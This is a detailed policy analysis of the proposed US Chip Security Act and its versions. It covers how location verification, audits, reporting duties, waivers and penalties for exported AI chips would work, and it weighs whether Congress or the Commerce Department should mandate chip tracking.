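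Both texts also limit the main requirement to techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the day the law takes effect. If someone developed a better way to protect the chip's key six months later, the law could require it only through the separate process for enhanced mechanisms.

### How long it could take

If the June amendment had become law on 31 December 2026, its deadlines would have been:

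- 29 July 2027: Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress.
- 27 September 2027: Commerce publishes proposed rules.
- 31 December 2027: the final rule is due and the main requirement applies.
- 31 December 2028: Commerce completes its first study of enhanced mechanisms.
- 31 December 2030: the two-year period for requiring those enhancements ends.

With the same starting date, S. 1705 would have imposed its main requirement by 29 June 2027. By the end of 2029, Commerce would also have had to require any further mechanisms it considered appropriate. As Rehman points out, the committee's version changed "shall" to "may" in this second provision, so Commerce could finish the study without requiring anything further.

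These dates are deadlines, and Commerce could act sooner. It already has much of the information it needs, because Nvidia's tracking software is in use and CSET and others have compared the main methods. But the June amendment would require Commerce to consult chip companies, security experts and academics before making its recommendations, and to seek public comment on its proposed rules.

The schedule leaves 95 days between the proposed and final rules. If the rules require regular reports, public comment under the Paperwork Reduction Act could take up 60 of those days, and OMB would still have to approve the reporting requirement. No published version of the bill exempts location reports from that law.

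### When an audit is enough

The June amendment lists four kinds of chip security mechanism:

1. Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site.
2. Periodic statements by an American company, one of its subsidiaries or another reliable company that all the chips are accounted for.
3. Timing checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
4. Other methods, or combinations of methods, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip hasn't gone to a destination of concern.

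The word "or" joins the last two items, so one kind can be enough. Rehman reads the committee's text the same way and notes that Commerce would choose the method.

The "attestations" in the amendment are statements by companies and are unrelated to the cryptographic proofs that chips produce. To use this method, an American company would have to certify that it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Microsoft could probably do so for a data centre it runs in Malaysia. It is less clear whether a foreign company that Commerce considered reliable could qualify alone, because the conditions about control mention only American companies and their subsidiaries.

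Even a thorough audit shows only where the chips were that day. Suppose a Malaysian data centre with 4,000 chips passes an audit in January and sends 1,000 of them to Shenzhen in February. A monthly timing check should show 1,000 missing replies in March. If audits were yearly, the next one would be the following January, eleven months after the chips left.

A data centre that knew the date of the next audit could also prepare for it. Rehman objects that the word "periodic" doesn't guarantee surprise inspections. The amendment doesn't specify who must conduct the audits, so Commerce would have to decide whether a seller could audit its own customer, as Super Micro did with its Southeast Asian buyer.

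The main requirement offers some protection, since the method must allow "reliable verification" and Commerce could rule that counting boxes doesn't meet that standard. Commerce could also set different requirements by region and company, such as monthly timing checks for new resellers in Southeast Asia and yearly audits for large American cloud companies. That would focus the most effort on the riskiest sales, but BIS can already vary its licence conditions this way.

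Commerce could therefore comply with the later versions without collecting any digital location data, because an auditor could visit and sign a paper report instead.

### What BIS would receive

None of the published versions requires a company to give BIS direct digital access to location data, whether through a live feed, a login to tracking software or a file in a particular format. The mandatory reports in the 2025 versions and the committee's text belong to the fourth of the five levels of access, in which a company reports to BIS only when something appears to be wrong.

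The versions differ over what a company must report. Under S. 1705, a licence holder must tell BIS promptly if it obtains "credible information" that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has been the target of tampering, but it doesn't have to look for such information.

Suppose 300 chips from a shipment of 2,000 fail to reply to a landmark server. The licence holder doesn't know where they are, but under S. 1705 it could argue that a missing reply isn't credible information that they have moved. The committee's text would require a report whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip hasn't gone illegally to a destination of concern. This is a better trigger than the one in S. 1705 because smugglers are likely to keep diverted chips offline.

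The committee's reporting trigger is also narrower because it leaves out transfers to an unapproved user in the same country, which S. 1705 covers. For example, if a chip in Malaysia changed owners there, a timing check could confirm that it was still in the country, and the committee's text would not require anyone to report the new owner.

The June amendment changes the committee's wording so that the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, rather than "includes" one. Commerce could then require companies to check their chips without requiring them to report the failures to BIS.

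All these versions separately allow Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. S. 1705, the July draft and the June amendment also let it verify a chip's ownership and location by any method it considers appropriate. BIS could plausibly use these powers to run its own landmark servers, collect monthly files or arrange access to a company's tracking system. These powers are the closest the bill comes to direct access, but Commerce could decide not to use them. Rehman argues that Congress should make the record compulsory.

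The texts also don't specify who would hold the data if Commerce didn't. It could be the buyer, Nvidia or a certified third party. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have to ask for comments on how companies should share information securely. It would also have to explain how the rules would work in countries with data localisation or privacy laws, and be flexible where those laws made it necessary.

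### Sales that need no licence

The main requirement in S. 1705 and the June amendment applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of covered chips, whether or not they need a licence. It would therefore extend well beyond BIS's licence conditions, covering chips that Amazon or G42 receives in the UAE under the July 2026 rule and those that a US-owned data centre in Malaysia can buy without a licence.

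BIS could probably achieve the same result with a general rule under ECRA, but it hasn't done so. The Act would oblige BIS to act and remove most of the doubt about whether it may require a security feature in a chip. The June amendment names timing checks in software or firmware as an acceptable mechanism, so a chip designer would struggle to argue that Congress had never considered them.

The reporting duty in the 2025 versions is narrower and applies only to those who have received "a license or other authorization" under ECRA. An approval as a validated end user would probably count, but a company that shipped chips under the ordinary rules without needing permission could argue that it had received neither. That company might then have no duty to report a missing chip, even though the chip would need a location mechanism.

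The June amendment solves this problem for Commerce's optional record by letting Commerce demand the necessary information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution or export. Commerce could ask Nvidia directly, even if a server builder held the licence or the sale didn't need one. It could also ask a distributor or the company guarding a data centre, although it might have trouble enforcing the demand abroad.

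The requirements would still miss some chips, because the amendment doesn't direct Commerce to apply them to chips in the United States. A smuggler could buy servers from an American reseller, with no location check set up on them, and secretly send them abroad. The export would be illegal, but it might go undetected because no one would be expecting the servers to reply to a check.

The main requirement also appears to apply only to future exports and transfers. A server that reached Malaysia in 2024 wouldn't need a security mechanism until someone sold it or moved it to another country. Commerce's power to verify locations is wider. It covers any chip that "has been exported", so BIS could still ask the current owner to take part in a check. The owner might refuse if its software didn't support the check.

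The requirement also would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip that stays in Malaysia. The June amendment directs Commerce to look for mechanisms that can show whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows mentions only diversion.

### Kill switches and exemptions

S. 1705 required Commerce to work with the Defense Department to study more intrusive controls. These included ways to verify which programs a chip was running and to change how a chip worked if someone had acquired it illegally. Commerce then had to require any extra mechanisms it found appropriate.

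The June amendment omits both subjects. Its later studies cover tamper resistance, costs, American technology leadership and industry feedback. The amendment also provides that nothing in the section should be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, or a location feature that needs physical changes to the hardware.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the bill as prohibiting features that disable chips without due process. S. 1705 contains no such ban. Under the later wording, the law wouldn't order a kill switch, but it also wouldn't stop Commerce from requiring one under another law. The June amendment expressly preserves Commerce's other powers under ECRA, although those powers are a weak basis for disabling chips.

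The same provision would let BIS set stricter licence conditions than the new law required. If Commerce accepted yearly audits from most companies, BIS could still demand monthly timing checks from a risky buyer that needed a licence.

The amendment exempts chip factories unless they also design the chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, would therefore not have to add a location feature, but Nvidia might have to. The amendment also exempts ordinary central processors, most network switch chips and products neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The location requirement might therefore not cover a cluster that a buyer assembled from powerful gaming cards.

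### Waivers, penalties and missed deadlines

The July draft introduced a waiver, which the June amendment revised. Under the June version, Commerce could suspend any requirement if it found that chip security mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security interests. It would also have to find that its ECRA powers hadn't dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips the rules didn't cover.

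Before using the waiver, Commerce would have to consult three other departments and give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. The July draft required only seven days' notice, but Commerce first had to try extending US controls to more foreign-made chips. Neither text gives Congress a vote. An administration that disliked tracking could therefore use the waiver to avoid much of the mandate, but it would have to explain its decision with figures that Congress could check.

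S. 1705 and the July draft specify no penalties, though BIS could have applied ECRA's existing penalties by putting the requirements into the EAR. The June amendment treats any breach of the new section as a breach of ECRA. Section 4819 of Title 50 allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations. The civil penalty can reach the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, which could be $200 million for a $100 million shipment of servers.

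The June amendment also applies ECRA's confidentiality rules to the information Commerce collects. Companies' location reports would have the same protection as their licence applications.

The Chip Security Act also extends ECRA's exemption from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. This would make a location rule harder for companies to challenge, but also make the mandate harder to enforce against Commerce. Ordinarily, people can sue under that law to make an agency take action that Congress has required and the agency has unlawfully delayed. With the exemption, a missed deadline would probably be left to congressional hearings and budgets, as missed inspections were under the 1997 supercomputer law.

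S. 1705 lacked the exemption, so a court might have reviewed a late or poorly reasoned rule under the ordinary standards, though a plaintiff would first have had to show harm from the delay or the rule. The June version gives BIS more legal protection and leaves supporters of tracking with less recourse if BIS does too little.

### Where the defence bill stands

The annual defence bill sets military policy and authorises spending, and members of Congress often attach unrelated measures to it because it nearly always passes. The House approved its first version of the fiscal 2027 bill by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026).

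Senate Democrats voted that month against starting debate on the Senate's version because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. But *Tech* (2026), a news report reproduced on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that senators planned to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the manager's amendment, a package of changes put together by the senators handling the bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Chinese government objected.

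The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over AI chip exports to countries of concern. It would also ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwells to those countries for 18 months. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, as named in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

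Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to approve the three measures. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in* that Scott agreed on 3 December, the day Jensen Huang testified before the committee. Shepardson and Freifeld link the measures' momentum partly to lawmakers' scrutiny of Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

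On 8 December, Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama released the combined text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which runs to more than 4,000 pages. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the text draws on all three chip bills.

The June amendment is a useful guide to the bill's tracking provisions, but the two may differ in important ways. Negotiators changed at least one other measure in the bill. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that the bill's version of the MATCH Act was weaker than the original. Negotiators may also have changed the Chip Security Act's list of acceptable mechanisms, or the word that makes reports to BIS optional.

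As of 9 December 2026, the combined bill was awaiting a House vote, which Reuters reported could come that week. The Senate must pass the same text before it goes to the president. If the tracking provisions keep the June deadlines, Commerce will have a year from the date the bill becomes law to impose the tracking requirements.

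## The dispute over whether Congress must act

The Commerce Department could probably have required tracking already, but the defence bill would order it to do so if the bill passes with its tracking provisions. Commerce officials have discussed mandatory tracking in public since 2024, and their reasons for not requiring it help to show whether an order from Congress is needed.

### What officials have said since 2024

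On 27 March 2024 Alan Estevez, who then led BIS, told reporters that supporters of mandatory tracking would "have to show that it's workable" before the agency tried to impose it. He had spent a lot of time at the Pentagon trying to track sensitive items in shipping containers, and had found it harder than people think. Export Compliance Daily reported that Matthew Axelrod, the head of enforcement, called the proposals "interesting". Thea Kendler, who ran export administration, said BIS expected companies to find out where their chips were going but was "not mandating that specific tracking". None of the three is quoted questioning BIS's legal power, and Estevez spoke as if a mandate would come from BIS.

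Within a year the agency had become more open to the idea and offered a timing check as an example in the AI Diffusion Rule. The new administration abandoned that rule but remained interested in tracking. In February 2025 Kessler (2025), then the nominee to lead BIS, testified that ECRA had given the agency "a broad mandate to protect critical technologies". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that Commerce and two White House offices work with industry to explore using new or existing location verification features to make sure that advanced chips aren't in countries of concern. That recommendation didn't commit anyone to a rule, but the plan gave the job to the executive branch and did not ask Congress for new powers.

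Little of this appears in the rules that followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left location reports out of its 2026 rules for China and the UAE. Kessler didn't mention tracking when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He complained that "our enforcement resources are spread too thin" and asked for the enforcement unit's budget to rise from $122 million to $301 million, its staff from 299 positions to 669, and its officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65. BIS's announcement of the November rule on remote access doesn't mention location verification either.

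Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the plainest statement on whether Congress must act. "I don't think we need the legislation," he said on 15 November 2026, according to *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). He thought the existing rules were enough if someone enforced them. Bessent was talking about the whole package of chip bills, and he doesn't speak for the Commerce Department. But the Treasury had just helped write the November rule, so his opinion carries more weight than his title suggests.

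Officials have given reasons of feasibility, policy and resources, and none appears to have said publicly that BIS lacks the authority. Their silence doesn't establish that BIS has it, since officials rarely volunteer that their agency lacks power. But if BIS thought it needed a statute, Kessler had a good opportunity to ask for one in July, and he asked for staff instead.

### The companies and groups on each side

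The best-organised opposition comes from companies that sell chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), issued on 3 March, objects to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Its members include Nvidia and AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. Both would have to write the firmware, and they could lose sales if foreign buyers came to distrust American chips. The bill's official text at that time required every chip to be "outfitted with" a location mechanism. Three weeks later the House committee approved a text that also accepts audits, which addresses the objection to on-chip mechanisms but not the objection to blanket mandates.

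Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him they could implement the bill's tracking measures. He recalled them saying, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

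Foster wants the bill to pass, so he isn't neutral, but Nvidia's public conduct supports his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia required overseas neoclouds to use its own tracking software. The claim that tracking is infeasible therefore has very little support. It is fairer to call tracking untested, at least for a large fleet whose operators are trying to cheat.

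Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify that licence before the chip could connect. Companies that see location checks as a first step towards remote control of their products can now cite a co-sponsor's plan to go further.

Some of the bill's supporters also have money at stake, because it would probably bring them customers. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies that specialise in tracking sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 in favour of the bill. They argued that tracking would lead to more sales and faster export approvals, because governments would trust the buyers more.

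One of them, GeoComply, checks users' locations for streaming and gambling companies. Its paper *The Chip Security Act* (2026), written with an advocacy group called the American Security Fund, calls it "physically impossible" to make a chip look closer to a landmark server than it is. That is true only if the distance is calculated using the fastest possible signal speed and nobody has copied the chip's key, which GeoComply optimistically calls "unextractable". GeoComply also expects location checks to be the main method under the bill, and it might have little to sell if Commerce accepted yearly audits instead.

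The advocacy groups that support the bill don't sell tracking, and they differ in their politics. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, republished *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary by one of its former analysts. Dorsey treats chips mainly as an issue of competition with China and argues that Nvidia's optional monitoring service lacked only a standard requirement to use it. Nvidia has since introduced part of that requirement itself, but it can withdraw that part and has no say over AMD's customers.

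The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, supports the bill through its Action Fund. The fund tries to reassure buyers that companies would keep the location data, notify the government only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and give no agency a live feed. It isn't asking for BIS to have direct access to the data.

### Reasons for a mandate

An administration can drop its own rule with little explanation. A press release was enough to stop enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, and a licence condition can disappear without any announcement. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cite unnamed sources who say that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled curbs on Nvidia's sales to China even though President Trump had approved action three times. If that is right, even the president's support may not be enough to make the department issue a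 rule.

Lutnick's background adds to lawmakers' distrust. Stanciuc describes a New York Times investigation which found that Cantor Fitzgerald, the firm Lutnick ran before handing it to his sons, had worked with Southeast Asian data centre companies that serve Chinese clients. This connection doesn't prove that business interests influenced any decision, but it gives Congress a reason to want the important choices written into law.

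Opponents can reply that the Commerce Department might neglect a statute too. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained to Lutnick in November that his department "fails to enforce its own controls". After Congress ordered it to check certain supercomputers, Commerce inspected only 27 per cent of them in the law's first year. Under the June amendment to the Chip Security Act, Commerce could also waive the requirements, and a missed deadline would be hard to challenge in court.

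Even so, a mandate would make neglect more visible, because Commerce would have to justify any waiver to Congress. The department has never had to explain why it left location data out of a licence.

A statute would also put all sellers under the same rule. Suppose BIS requires monthly checks in one server builder's licence and forgets them in another's. A buyer with something to hide will go to the second builder, and the first will lose a sale. Nvidia's new requirement has a similar weakness, because a neocloud that dislikes it can look for AMD chips instead.

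BIS could solve this problem with a general rule under ECRA, so the need for equal treatment doesn't by itself require Congress to act. Neither a rule nor a statute would bind Chinese designers such as Huawei, whose chips foreign buyers could choose if they disliked tracking. The chip industry expects to lose sales this way, while the Action Fund expects the opposite, because BIS's alternative to tracking is to restrict sales to whole regions where smuggling is common. Nvidia's overseas customers will provide an early test of both predictions. A mandate would not guarantee the faster approvals that the tracking companies promise, since BIS would still decide each licence application.

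Funding is a weaker reason for Congress to act. An agency with a legal duty can tell Congress that it needs more staff, but Congress sets budgets separately, and the 1997 supercomputer law provided no money for inspectors. Both sides cite BIS's staff shortage. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group focused on national security, argues that BIS can't keep up with smuggling at its current scale and needs location verification. An opinion article, DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, argues that Congress should drop the mandate and give BIS more money and staff.

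BIS can use both location checks and stronger enforcement. Kessler requested a $179 million increase for enforcement, about 14 times Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate of the yearly cost of landmark servers. CSIS asks whether technical controls can substitute for institutional enforcement, and timing checks clearly can't. A mandate without more investigators could leave BIS with a long list of missing chips and too few people to look for them.

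A statute would also reduce legal doubt, mostly about whether BIS can require a feature in the chip, since it can almost certainly demand location reports already. GeoComply cites the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces financial sanctions, as a precedent for the bill. OFAC expects online financial companies to know whether their users are in sanctioned places, and recommends using geolocation data to check. OFAC made that recommendation in guidance it issued in 2021, so it is at least as good a precedent for BIS acting under its existing powers.

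### Reasons to leave the matter to BIS

The November rule shows how quickly BIS can act when the White House wants it to. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on ECRA to impose new controls without prior notice or comment. The rule took effect three days after it was filed for public inspection.

The rule also gives BIS two good opportunities to require location data. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, and could add a location requirement when it revises the text. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence, and BIS could put location conditions in every licence it grants them. Under the June amendment's deadlines, by contrast, the main requirement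 might not apply until the end of 2027.

This is a strong argument that BIS can act before Congress does, but it gives little reason to expect that BIS will. The AI Action Plan raised the subject almost a year and a half ago, and BIS has since approved the export of hundreds of thousands of chips to China with no known requirement to report where they are.

Discretion also lets BIS fit the condition to the buyer. A uniform rule would either burden an established cloud company for little benefit or require too little of a new reseller. But the June amendment would also let Commerce vary its requirements, so a mandate need not be uniform.

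Conditions that officials can adjust are also open to bargaining. Nvidia resisted some of the terms of the ByteDance licence, and foreign governments can also apply pressure. By July 2026, BIS had added nothing to the Entity List for eight months. Legis1, a congressional news service, reports that critics in both parties saw this as a sign that enforcement had given way to trade diplomacy with Beijing. If BIS could waive a location condition, officials might bargain it away too. A statutory minimum would limit how much they could concede, as long as the waiver was hard to use.

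Opponents also worry that Congress will choose a bad method and be slow to correct it. Under the supercomputer law's speed threshold, inspectors would have been visiting ordinary office computers within a few years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that hackers might attack any new feature in a chip.

Supporters answer that the bill doesn't choose a method. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, points out in *The Chip Security Act* that companies could use software, firmware, hardware or possibly on-site inspections. Dorsey praises the bill for letting companies decide, although the committee's text gives that choice to Commerce. The Action Fund answers the objection that many data centres have no internet connection, and so couldn't respond to a timing check, by saying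 the bill would let them have an audit instead.

The reply resolves the concern about an outdated method, but it makes a weak one, such as a yearly audit, more likely. Congress could avoid both problems by requiring a result, such as detecting a missing chip within 60 days, and letting BIS choose the method. The published texts require reliable verification but set no such deadline. The sponsors don't claim that their bill would catch everyone. In a March 2026 letter, Senator Cotton's office conceded that "no tool is foolproof".

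### CSET's advice to begin with a flexible rule

CSET recommends that if policymakers pursue location verification, regulators start with a flexible rule that lets each responsible company choose its method. After a testing period, BIS could require the methods that had worked best or leave the choice open. This would meet much of the industry's objection to untested technology, because companies would test the methods before BIS decided whether to require particular ones.

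Companies would have limited choice under CSET's flexible rule. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers, said in an interview with Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a company's method would have to meet all four of CSET's criteria, and that only timing checks and physical inspections currently do. The June amendment would accept a periodic inventory at the buyer's site, which might not meet those criteria, so CSET's rule could be stricter than the proposed mandate.

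Cost would also probably lead most companies to use timing checks and keep physical inspections for sites without a network connection or for chips that failed to reply. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks.

CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS, rather than a chip designer, to run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports. An outside operator would have less to lose from finding a diversion, but if chip designers paid it and could switch to a competitor, it might hesitate to report their best customers. The companies now lobbying for the bill would be natural candidates to run the servers, so BIS would need to audit their results and be willing to withdraw their certification.

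BIS could set up most of this under ECRA by writing the criteria into a general rule and certifying several operators to avoid conflict with the ban on application fees. A statute could add a deadline for the testing to end. Without one, companies that dislike tracking would have a reason to keep testing, and BIS could keep waiting for the proof that Estevez asked for in 2024.
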